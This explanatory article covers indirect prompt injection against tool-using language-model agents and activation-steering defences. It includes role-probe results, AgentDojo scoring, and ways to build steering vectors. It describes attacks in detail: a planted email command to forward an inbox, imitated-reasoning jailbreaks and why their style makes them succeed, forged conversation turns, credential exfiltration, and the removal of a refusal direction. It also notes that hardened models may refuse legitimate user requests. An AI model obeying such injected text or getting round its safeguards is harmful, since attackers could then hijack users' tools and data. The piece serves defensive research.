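# Steering a model's internal sense of role to defend tool-using agents against injected instructions

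## What is an injected instruction, and what is a direction inside a model?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software agents built around a large language model. Such an agent calls tools, which are programs that fetch a web page, read a mailbox or make a payment. Whatever a tool returns goes into the model's input, so an attacker who can write part of that text can put instructions in it. If the model follows them, the attacker can use the agent's tools without having access to the agent.

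Activation steering is one proposed defence against prompt injection. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and steering changes some of those numbers while the model runs, without changing its trained weights. The aim is to shift the activations of retrieved text so that the model uses the text as information and does not follow commands inside it.

### An email that gives orders

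Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and its mail-reading tool returns three messages. Two are ordinary, but the third, from Bob, proposes a meeting at ten and then tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent should report that Bob wants to meet at ten, but if the injected instruction hijacks it, it calls its forwarding tool. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same case as its opening illustration and distinguishes it from direct injection, where the person typing to the application supplies the hostile text.

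The same failure can happen without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email client running on Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. The client was told never to act on requests found in emails, and its only task was to summarise. When one email asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, the client sent it.

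To measure the tendency, they inserted a short unrelated question into a task, once among the instructions and once inside the data. For example, a model might have to judge the sentiment of a product review that ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the review. Their separation score covers the cases where the answer word appears when the question is among the instructions. It is the share of those cases where the word does not appear when the question is in the data, so a perfect model would score 1. None of the models they tested came close to full separation, and prompting or fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are now old and the inserted questions were not attacks, so the score is better evidence about the cause of the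 problem than about the risk to any current agent.

Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that prompt injection has any such fix. A database engine processes commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

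### One sequence, divided by tags

A model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chat template is the rule that turns a conversation into that sequence. OpenAI's documented template for its open-weights gpt-oss models begins every message with a special marker and a header that names the message's role. A second marker separates the header from the content, and a third ends the message.

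For the email task, the sequence begins with the system text, which contains general settings, the operator's instructions and the list of available tools. The user's request comes next, followed by the model's own reasoning and its call to the mail tool. The tool result follows, under a header with the tool's name, and contains all three emails. The sequence ends with the opening of a new assistant message, which the model continues. Bob's command is therefore a stretch of tokens later in the same sequence as the user's request, and the same weights process both.

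The role tags are supposed to keep the two apart. OpenAI's ranking for gpt-oss gives system text the most authority, followed by the operator's instructions, the user, the assistant and finally the tool. But a model follows the tags only because it was trained to. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One was trained with each user message enclosed between a pair of instruction markers, and the other with a "user" tag in front of each message. Either model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers.

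Developers instil the ranking in the same way. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on conversations with commands planted in search results, training it to answer as if the planted text were absent. The model became much more resistant to attacks, including kinds left out of the training data. But it learned this resistance from examples, and no rule in the software enforces it. Researchers are still extending the training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a scheme with five levels of authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the attacker's wording often influences the model more than the provider's tags do.

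### Reading a property off the activations

If a model registers the source of a piece of text, the information has to be somewhere in its activations. The usual place to look is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each token has its own vector. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and every layer reads the current vector and adds its output to it. After layer ℓ the vector is

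h = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ.

Each token's vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A layer adds to this vector through two operations. Attention copies information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small feed-forward network works on each token separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the vector until a later layer removes it. Steering depends on this property, because a vector that an engineer adds persists in the same way.

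A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space. To find how far a token's vector extends along it, one takes the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The answer is the projection. Take three entries instead of thousands, with invented values, and let d = (0.6, 0, 0.8) be a direction along which text from users scores high. The word "summarise" in the user's request has the vector (2, −1, 3), so its projection is

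0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6.

The word "ten" in Bob's meeting proposal has the vector (1, 4, −0.5), so its projection is 0.2. If the word "forward" in his planted command has the vector (2.5, 1, 2), its projection is 3.1. The command lies close to the user's request along this direction and far from the rest of the email, and a steering edit would move it back toward the rest of the email.

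A linear probe turns such measurements into a classifier. It computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability, with weights fitted on labeled examples. The weights, scaled to length 1, are also a direction. *Get my drift?* (2024) used linear probes to detect when a model had drifted from its task. The role probes of Ye and colleagues give each token a probability for every role, and userness is the probability for "user".

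Researchers commonly grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two emails with injections score 3.1 and 0.9, and two clean ones score 0.2 and 1.4. There are four ways to pair an injected email with a clean one, and the injected email scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

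Published values can be very high. *DriftNet* (2026) cites probes from earlier work that exceeded 0.90 on eight models. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a probe for agents that operate a computer reached 0.998 on injections displayed on the screen but only 0.771 on injections in tool output. To catch 95% of the tool-output attacks, it also had to flag about 84% of clean steps. The test set had only 20 runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. More importantly, control experiments showed that the probe could have reached 0.998 by detecting surface features, such as the presence of overlaid text, rather than malicious content. Even a probe without that flaw shows only that the information is present in the activations. Testing whether the model's behaviour depends on that information requires an intervention.

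### Why an edit to the email changes the reply

A model processes Bob's email before it writes any of its reply. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of memory management in model serving, divides a model's work into two phases. In prefill, the model processes its input, usually many tokens at once. In generation, also called decoding, it produces one token at a time.

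Attention connects the two phases. At each layer, the model computes two more vectors, a key and a value, from each token's residual stream. The key controls how strongly other tokens draw on this one, and the value is what they draw. The model stores both in a cache during prefill. For each new token, it then computes a query, compares it with all the stored keys and takes in a weighted mixture of the stored values. The cache saves time because without it the model would have to process the whole input again for every new token, as *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) explains in its study of long agent tasks.

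Suppose a defender alters the residual stream of the email's tokens at layer 12 during prefill. The layers above compute the email's keys and values from the altered vectors and store them in the cache. The defender doesn't edit the tokens the model then generates, but the change still affects them because they attend to those cached keys and values. The system text and the user's request keep their original states because they come before the email, and no token attends to later ones.

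Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, builds a defence on this arrangement. It edits every token of every tool result during prefill and leaves generation alone.

### Scoring an attack and a defence

A defence needs at least two scores, one for security and one for usefulness, because an agent that refuses all work is safe but useless. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the most common test in this field, keeps these scores separate. It has an agent carry out tool calls in four simulated workspaces: an office suite with email and calendar, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. For example, a call that sends an email changes the simulated mailbox. A task can take up to 18 calls. The first version had 97 user tasks, and pairing each one with every attacker's goal in the same environment gave 629 security cases.

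The attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. After each run, one function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Both are ordinary code that inspects the outcome, including the state of the environment. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

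They define three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effect.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

If an agent summarises the email but also forwards the inbox, the attack counts as successful and the agent fails on utility under attack. An agent that stops working when it reads Bob's message also fails on utility under attack, but the attack does not succeed.

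In 2024, every model completed fewer than 66% of the benchmark's tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Those figures are out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings of user task and attack.

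Russinovich calls the attack success rate on AgentDojo the compromise rate, and reports benign utility as a percentage of the same model's utility without a defense. This percentage makes models easier to compare, but it is coarse for weak ones. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model he tested, completed only 13 to 15 of 56 tasks without a defense, so one task changes its percentage by about seven points.

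### What each side controls

The attacker in this setting can only write content that reaches the model through tool results, and cannot change the system text, the user's request, the tool definitions or the servers. Russinovich assumes that the attacker may know exactly how the defence works, which makes the test much harder than one that uses a fixed list of known attacks.

Bob can try to trigger a call that the user never wanted, such as forwarding the inbox, which Russinovich calls tool hijack. In parameter manipulation, the call is legitimate but Bob changes one of its arguments. For example, if the user has asked the agent to send Bob a file, Bob's email might get it to attach a different one. A user may also tell the agent to do whatever Bob's email asks. Russinovich places this case, delegated authority, outside the scope of his defence, because the model is then arguably right to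 obey and the mistake was giving it that permission.

The defender must be able to change the model's activations while it runs, and must know where each tool result begins and ends. The boundaries are easy to find because the software that assembles the input places them. However, if the user pastes Bob's email into the request, the text falls under the user's tag and the edit doesn't apply to it. The need to change activations restricts the method far more. A company that runs an open-weights model on its own servers can do this, and the provider of a closed model could too, but a customer who reaches a model only through a provider's interface cannot.

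## Do language models represent who is speaking as a direction?

Steering needs a direction, and the obvious candidate is one that separates user text from tool text. Ye and colleagues found such directions in four open-weights models. But text that sounds like a user's message scores high along them even inside tool tags, so the directions reflect how text sounds more than where it came from. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the score also predicts which injections succeed. Russinovich found the same link on that model but not on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B.

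### A probe that can learn only the tag

A role probe trained on ordinary conversations could label nearly every token correctly without learning anything about the tags. Text inside user tags is full of questions and requests, and text inside reasoning tags reads like clipped notes, so the probe could rely on those differences alone. If it then gave Bob's planted command a high userness, nobody could tell whether the model had represented the command as coming from the user or the probe had only detected a request.

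Ye and colleagues avoided this by holding the text constant. They took 250 non-conversational passages from two collections of pretraining text and made five copies of each, wrapping the copies in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags respectively. This gave about 1,250 sequences per model, or 1.28 million tokens. Any consistent difference between the five sets of activations has to come from the tag.

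A text's position could still have revealed its role. Many reasoning models put their reasoning inside the assistant message, so the final answer always comes later in the sequence. To control for this, the researchers put random filler where the reasoning would go and added matching filler at the start of the other versions.

For each layer they then fitted a linear probe on the passage tokens, leaving out the tags themselves. For each role r it computes a score, called a logit, from a token's vector h, fitted weights w_r and a constant b_r:

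s_r = w_r · h + b_r

The probe converts the five logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(r | h) = exp(s_r) / [exp(s_system) + exp(s_user) + exp(s_reasoning) + exp(s_assistant) + exp(s_tool)]

Toolness, the counterpart of userness, is P(tool | h). Subtracting one logit from another gives

s_user − s_tool = (w_user − w_tool) · h + (b_user − b_tool),

so the choice between "user" and "tool" depends only on how far h extends along the single vector w_user − w_tool. Scaled to length 1, that vector is a role direction. The fit takes no account of what the model does after reading the text.

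The researchers accepted a probe only if it labeled held-out passages accurately and identified the roles in real conversations, which were absent from its training data.

### Style outweighs the tag

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to one conversation on gpt-oss-20b, in which a user asks for advice on growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the probes gave the user's messages an average probability of 74% for "user", the model's reasoning 85% for "reasoning", and its replies 96% for "assistant". These figures come from the middle layer, which the researchers use by default.

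They then deleted every tag. The reasoning still scored 83%, the user's messages 75% and the replies 92%, although a probe trained only on the effects of tags should have had nothing to detect. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, as if a user had pasted it in. The reasoning scored 85% for "reasoning" and only 2% for "user".

The style of a text therefore moves its activations along the same directions as a tag does, and in this conversation style moved them further than the tags did. But the turns stayed in their original order, which the model could also have used to infer each speaker.

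A larger test, closer to an agent's situation, used 200 conversations with real user messages. Each of four models wrote its own replies, and the researchers wrapped everything in tool tags. If the tags determined the role that the models assigned to the text, userness would fall to about zero and toolness would rise to about 100%.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
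|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tag had some effect, since toolness never exceeded 5.3% when the same messages were in user tags. But user-style text still scored 76 to 88% userness inside tool tags, and this pattern held from the early layers onward. Text in the style of an assistant's reply scored even higher for its own role, at 85 to 98% for "assistant".

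Position in the sequence also competes with the tag, as style does. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of a sequence scored close to 100% for "system", while a correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%.

These results do not show that the model fails entirely to register the tag. Every training passage had the same style in all five versions, so training did not penalize the probe for using directions that style also affects. The vector could hold other information about the tag elsewhere. Ye and colleagues say that tag and style share a representation only "up to overlapping linear projections".

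### From role scores to successful attacks

A model's mistake about the source of a text matters for security only if it changes what the model does. Ye and colleagues tested whether it does with two kinds of attack, and in both they measured the role score before the model generated anything.

One attack adds text that imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that a harmful request is allowed. The researchers tested it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Without the imitated reasoning, at most 4% of requests succeeded on any model. With it, an average of about 60% succeeded, ranging from 17% on the most resistant model to more than 80% on the least resistant ones. Absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%).

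Success depended heavily on style. When another language model reworded the same arguments in ordinary prose, average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the sentence structure cut success to 26%, and replacing one characteristic two-word phrase cut it to 42%.

The role scores followed the same pattern. On gpt-oss-20b, the imitated reasoning had an average "reasoning" score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded version. The researchers pooled the original and reworded versions into 626 attempts and grouped them by this score. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest.

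The other experiment is closer to an ordinary indirect prompt injection. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same but wrote 212 versions of the text around it, in some of which they attributed the command to the user, a tool or some other source. They averaged userness over the command's tokens only.

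Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Versions that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by userness. Simply claiming that the command came from the user therefore raised its userness, even though the direction used to measure userness was fitted only on real tags.

Userness predicts an attack's success even after accounting for the possibility that claiming to be the user simply makes a better attack. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from userness and the claimed role together. The coefficient on userness was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30. If userness runs from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, whatever role the text claims.

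The scores also predicted failures when there was no attacker. In 160 prompts where the system text and the user gave conflicting instructions, the ratio of the system score to userness predicted which one gpt-oss-20b would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens.

### Recognising an attack without registering its source

Most models resist most ordinary injections. In an earlier agent test by Ye and colleagues, plain injected commands succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26%. If role tags have so little effect on the activations, the resistance needs another explanation.

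The researchers consider two reasons a model might ignore an injected request for credential files. The first, role perception, is that the model recognizes that the text came from a tool and therefore ignores any command in it, however the attacker phrased it. The second, attack memorization, is that the model learned in training that such requests are usually attacks. The researchers argue that current models depend on memorization. They cite tests in which human attackers who could keep trying broke models with near-perfect benchmark scores almost every time. A model that had only memorized known attacks would fail this way against new ones.

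They also argue that more training of this kind has drawbacks. A model trained to rely less on text that resembles reasoning will also rely less on its own reasoning, unless it can tell the two apart. A model trained to treat every upload request as suspicious will sometimes refuse its user's requests, so the model rather than the user decides what to allow.

Their results on gpt-oss-120b fit the argument. Ordinary user messages kept 85% userness inside tool tags, yet plain injections almost never worked. Something other than the role score stopped the injected commands, unless they scored far lower than ordinary messages.

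Warnings in the current prompt can also help a model resist injected instructions, so resistance that doesn't come from role perception doesn't have to come from memorized attacks. Russinovich replayed attacks that had succeeded in LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to hijack an email assistant. About 7% of them worked on gpt-oss-20b without any defense. In 73% of the failures he analysed, the model quoted the attacker's request while declining it, which looks like the recognition Ye and colleagues describe. But the contest's prompts contained two warnings against following instructions in emails, and when Russinovich removed both, the attacks' success rate rose from 7% to 25% on a sample of 256.

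### What style alone could explain

In both of their attack experiments, Ye and colleagues changed the wording and then measured the role score and the outcome. The experiments establish that wording affects both. The outcome can't have influenced the score, because they measured the score first. It is harder to show that the wording changes the outcome by changing the role score.

The 626 attempts with imitated reasoning are weak evidence on this point. Half used the original style and half the reworded one, and the two halves had very different role scores, so sorting by score largely separates the two versions. Success would rise from group to group even if the model never used the role score, as long as the style increased success in some other way.

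In a blog post, Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, repeated the experiment on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful prompts. The main effects reappeared, but among attempts in the same style, the role score no longer predicted success. About 95% of the difference in activations between the two styles lay outside the directions that the role probe measures. Rewording the attacks therefore changed much more than the role score, and any of those changes could have made them fail. With one model and 16 prompts, the evidence is suggestive at most, and Mogford regards the causal question as unresolved.

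A co-author of the paper replied under Mogford's post and conceded part of the point. He wrote that rewording changes many things at once, so the imitated-reasoning experiment can't easily rule out another cause. He also described the probe's directions as downstream measurements of the model's internal sense of role, not the variable that drives behaviour.

He defended the agent experiment more firmly because its command is identical in every attempt. A hidden common cause would have to vary with the real role tags when the content is fixed, respond to false claims about the source, and influence whether the model complies. He argued that anything with all three properties is the model's sense of role or part of it. He compared this reasoning to the instrumental-variable method in economics, where researchers study a cause they can't control by using something else that shifts it.

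That method requires the shift to affect the outcome only through the cause in question, so here the surrounding text would have to affect success only by changing the apparent role. But text that marks a break in the web page could also make the command more prominent, and raise userness as a side effect. The text would then affect success and userness separately, and the hidden cause of success needn't be what the probe measures. The regression controls for the role the text claims, but not for prominence or formatting. The agent experiment is still the better of the two pieces of evidence, since it rules out the content of the command as an explanation.

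### A second model without the link

Ye and colleagues measured the link between userness and attack success only on gpt-oss-20b. Russinovich examined gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, scoring each injected span by its user logit minus its tool logit. He compared that score with the one for the legitimate record beside it in the same tool result. For Bob's email, this would mean comparing the planted command with the harmless text around it.

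On gpt-oss-20b, the injected span was more tool-like than the neighbouring record in 96% of samples, which suggests that injections don't stand out from ordinary data by resembling the user. Yet successful attacks had higher userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers.

The two findings are compatible because userness can rank attacks by how likely they are to succeed without separating them from the data around them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the legitimate record has a userness score of 1.0 and two injected commands score 0.8 and 0.2. Both commands are more tool-like than the record, but the one at 0.8 may succeed where the one at 0.2 fails.

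The 96% figure is compatible with the userness of 76 to 88% that Ye and colleagues found inside tool tags. They scored everyday chat messages on an absolute scale, whereas Russinovich compared planted commands with the neighbouring text. When Ye and colleagues attacked agents using imitated reasoning, the injected commands averaged only 51% userness. Russinovich concludes that whether a planted command scores above or below its neighbours depends on the texts and on how the attacker frames the command.

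On Qwen3-30B, the role score did not predict whether an attack would succeed. Across the framings tested, the scores of successful and failed attacks differed by at most 0.16 logits, where a difference of 1 would multiply the odds by about 2.7. Injected text did not read as system text on either model at the layers examined, so the attacks do not appear to have worked by passing as system instructions either.

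Qwen3-30B is also one of the four models on which Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can override its tag in the role reading, yet on this model the reading has no visible connection with whether the model obeys. Russinovich's steering tests show the same difference between the two models. The reading may fail to predict obedience on Qwen3-30B because of his particular framings, or because the model encodes its sense of role in a form the probe misses. Either way, the link measured on one model does not carry over to the other, so userness can't be used as a general measure of whether an injection will work.

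Role confusion may still describe what many attackers exploit. Forged conversation turns and forged tool calls made up 90 to 97% of the contest attacks that worked on the two undefended models. In the successful runs, the models attributed the attacker's request to the user or the system in their written reasoning. The contest was aimed at other models, so these attacks are weak evidence of how common such forgeries are elsewhere. But in these attacks, Qwen3-30B treated injected text as if it came from a trusted source, and the role probe gave no warning of it.

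## How is a steering vector built and applied?

A role score can predict which attacks succeed without influencing the outcome. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activations along it and see what the model does. The vector they add or subtract is called a steering vector. They build it by subtracting the model's activations on one group of example texts from its activations on another, but its effect depends on which texts they choose, where in the model they read the activations, and how they apply the edit.

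### From one pair of prompts to a standard method

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues built a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations entering one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations on the prompt "I hate you because", the model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". This method, called activation addition, requires no training. When they added a wedding vector at the most effective layer of GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without the vector.

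Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to decide where to make the edit. Each layer's attention step consists of many parallel units called heads. The researchers fitted a probe to every head on labeled true and false answers and steered only the heads with the most accurate probes. This raised the score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a test built around common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

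In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) distinguished between reading a property from the activations and controlling it, two tasks that earlier work had tended to conflate. They warned that a method that reads a property well may not control it well. They computed their own directions using principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of differences varies most.

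A vector built from one pair of prompts also captures any other differences between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They steered seven behaviours of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including refusal and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Most later work uses some version of their method.

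*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that removing a single direction in 13 open chat models stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. The result encouraged the idea that obedience to injected commands might also depend on one direction. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found geometrically distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

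### Matched pairs and a subtraction

Building a steering vector starts with two groups of texts that ideally differ in only one factor. For prompt injection, that factor is whether a command has authority. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, used pairs such as "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" and "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76". The command is identical, but the user authorizes it only in the first version. They also wrote each version with and without quotation marks around the command, so that punctuation would not reveal whether the command was authorized. With 60 contents and six ways of phrasing them, this gave 1,440 prompts per model.

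The next step is to run the model on every text and record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. The last token is a common choice because attention lets it draw on everything before it. Yu and colleagues used the final input token before the agent acts, which they call the pre-action token. Another choice is to average the residual stream over a span of tokens.

The token position matters because some tokens reveal the label. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built a direction for deception from pairs of prompts in which the system text described the assistant as either honest or deceptive. In both, the assistant began the same true statement about Pluto, and they recorded activations only at the tokens of that statement. Had they included the system text, the vector could have reflected little more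 than the difference between the words "honest" and "deceptive".

Averaging comes next. With n texts in each group, the two means are

μ₊ = (h₁⁺ + … + hₙ⁺) / n and μ₋ = (h₁⁻ + … + hₙ⁻) / n,

and the difference in means is

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

Dividing v by its own length ‖v‖ gives the direction d, which has length 1.

In an example with invented values, the authorized version of a pair about arithmetic has the vector (4, 1, 2) and the data version has (1, 2, 2), so the difference is (3, −1, 0). In a pair about the weather, the vectors are (5, 6, 0) and (2, 5, 0), so the difference is (3, 1, 0). Subtraction removes most of the topic's effect because both versions in a pair share the topic. Averaging the two differences cancels the −1 and 1 in the second entry and gives v = (3, 0, 0). Dividing v by its length, 3, gives d = (1, 0, 0).

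The length of v measures how far apart the two groups are. Normalising v discards this distance so that the researcher can set the steering strength separately.

Zou and colleagues found that 5 to 128 examples are usually enough to build a steering vector. For an agent in AgentDojo's Slack environment, Yu and colleagues found that a vector built from 32 training runs lowered attack success by 9.8 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for one built from all 240, so 32 runs gave most of the benefit.

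The same calculation produces both main kinds of direction. Comparing commands with and without authority gives a role direction, while comparing runs in which the agent followed an injection with runs in which it resisted gives a behavioural direction. Yu and colleagues built both. The groups for a behavioural direction are harder to match, because researchers can't choose in advance which attacks will succeed. If the successful attacks are longer or more formal, the difference in means will include length or formality too.

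### Why the best probe can steer badly

A role probe's weights already supply a direction that could be used for steering. When Li and colleagues compared the two methods on LLaMA-7B, however, the difference in means worked better than a probe's weights. They chose the best dose for each direction separately. The model scored 30.5% on truthful and informative answers without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's weights, and 42.3% with the difference in means.

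A small example shows how a probe can be better at reading and worse at steering. Suppose that authority adds 2 to the first entry of a token's vector and does nothing else. Suppose also that formality, which has nothing to do with authority, adds equally to both the first and second entries. Four tokens might then look like this:

| | Informal text | Formal text |
|---|---|---|
| Command with authority | (1, 0) | (4, 3) |
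| Same command as data | (−1, 0) | (2, 3) |

The mean of the top row is (2.5, 1.5) and the mean of the bottom row is (0.5, 1.5), so the difference in means is (2, 0). Used as a probe, this vector has an AUROC of only 0.75, because the formal data token scores higher than the informal command with authority. A probe that subtracts the second entry from the first cancels the influence of formality. Both commands with authority then score 1 and both data tokens score −1, so the AUROC is 1.

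For steering, the difference in means works better than the probe's direction. Adding the difference in means, (2, 0), turns either data token into exactly the matching command with authority. The probe's direction is (0.71, −0.71), and a step of the same length along it is (1.41, −1.41). That step changes the first entry too little and also changes the second entry, which doesn't depend on authority. The probe uses the second entry to correct its reading, but that correction may not affect the model's behavior. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) gives the same explanation for true and false statements, and found that difference-in-means directions influenced the model's output more than probe directions did.

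Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes. Let Σ be the covariance matrix within the groups, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. Each direction in the range is proportional to

(Σ + kI)⁻¹ v,

where I is the identity matrix and k is a positive number. When k is very large, the variation within groups hardly matters and the direction is the difference in means. As k gets smaller, the direction corrects more strongly for that variation, as the probe in the example does.

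In the test by Li and colleagues, the difference in means disturbed the model's ordinary predictions more than the probe's weights did, so part of its advantage could have come from a stronger edit. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing all directions at an equal side effect, measured by how much the edit changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences.

They tested truthfulness and sentiment on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference in means as the best probes were. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the extremes did 27 to 56% better than the difference in means.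 But when they used matching texts for probing and steering, that gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

The difference in means does not always steer best. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bajwa and Poesio found the usual pattern for deception and for awareness of high stakes, with logistic regression detecting best and the difference in means steering best. The pattern reversed for sycophancy. Their sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the difference. The best steering direction came from a probe that had learned to concentrate on that word. They did not try steering with a difference in means taken at the last token, so the reversal may come from the averaging rather than the kind of direction.

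The choice sometimes makes little difference because the two directions are nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.94 to 0.99 in three of four cases. In the fourth, honesty on a Qwen model, the groups overlapped more and the similarity fell to 0.80. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases because it separates the groups better. That reasoning depends on better separation producing better steering, which Sadeghi and Becker's results contradict for the concepts they tested.

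A model may depend on its sense of role even if editing along a role probe's weights doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the probe's direction may be a poor one for steering. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the probe's weights only to read the model's sense of role, and using the difference in means to edit it.

### Four ways to edit a token

Once the direction d is fixed, several methods can change a token's vector h along it. In the formulas below, h · d is the projection of h onto d.

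**Constant addition** moves every token by the same amount:

h′ = h + αd.

A positive α strengthens the property and a negative α weakens it. Panickssery and colleagues used this operator with the unnormalised vector v in place of d. The operator's weakness, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, is that it does not adjust for how much of the property is already present. It therefore shifts the activations for a harmless sentence in an email by the same amount as those for a command.

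**Removal of the projection** sets the property's score to zero:

h′ = h − (h · d)d.

Removing the projection onto the steering vector moves each token's activation only as far as needed to bring that projection to zero, so there is no steering strength to choose. However, zero may not be a normal value. If ordinary tool results have an average projection of 1, removal leaves them all slightly abnormal.

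**Subtraction with rescaling** first computes u = h − αd and then restores the original length:

h′ = (‖h‖ / ‖u‖) u.

The rescaling keeps the edit from making a token's vector unusually long or short, but it also slightly changes all the other entries, including those unrelated to role.

**Excess subtraction** is the operator that Yu and colleagues use:

h′ = h − λ max(0, h · d − μ) d.

Here μ is the average projection on benign prompts and λ is the dose. A token whose projection is at or below μ stays the same. For a token with a projection above μ, λ = 1 lowers the projection to μ, and a larger λ lowers it below μ.

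Suppose d = (1, 0, 0), the benign mean is 1, and a token in Bob's planted command has the vector (3, 4, 0). Its projection is 3 and its length is 5. A token in his harmless meeting proposal has the vector (0.5, 4, 0). The edits have the following effects:

| Edit | Planted command (3, 4, 0) | Meeting proposal (0.5, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 2 along d | (1, 4, 0) | (−1.5, 4, 0) |
| Remove the projection | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
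| Subtract 2, then rescale | (1.21, 4.85, 0) | (−1.42, 3.77, 0) |
| Excess subtraction, λ = 1 | (1, 4, 0) | (0.5, 4, 0) |
| Excess subtraction, λ = 2 | (−1, 4, 0) | (0.5, 4, 0) |

For the command, subtracting 2 gives a vector of length √17, or about 4.12. Multiplying by 5/4.12 restores the original length of 5, but it also raises the second entry from 4 to 4.85 and the projection from 1 to 1.21. Rescaling therefore undoes part of the subtraction.

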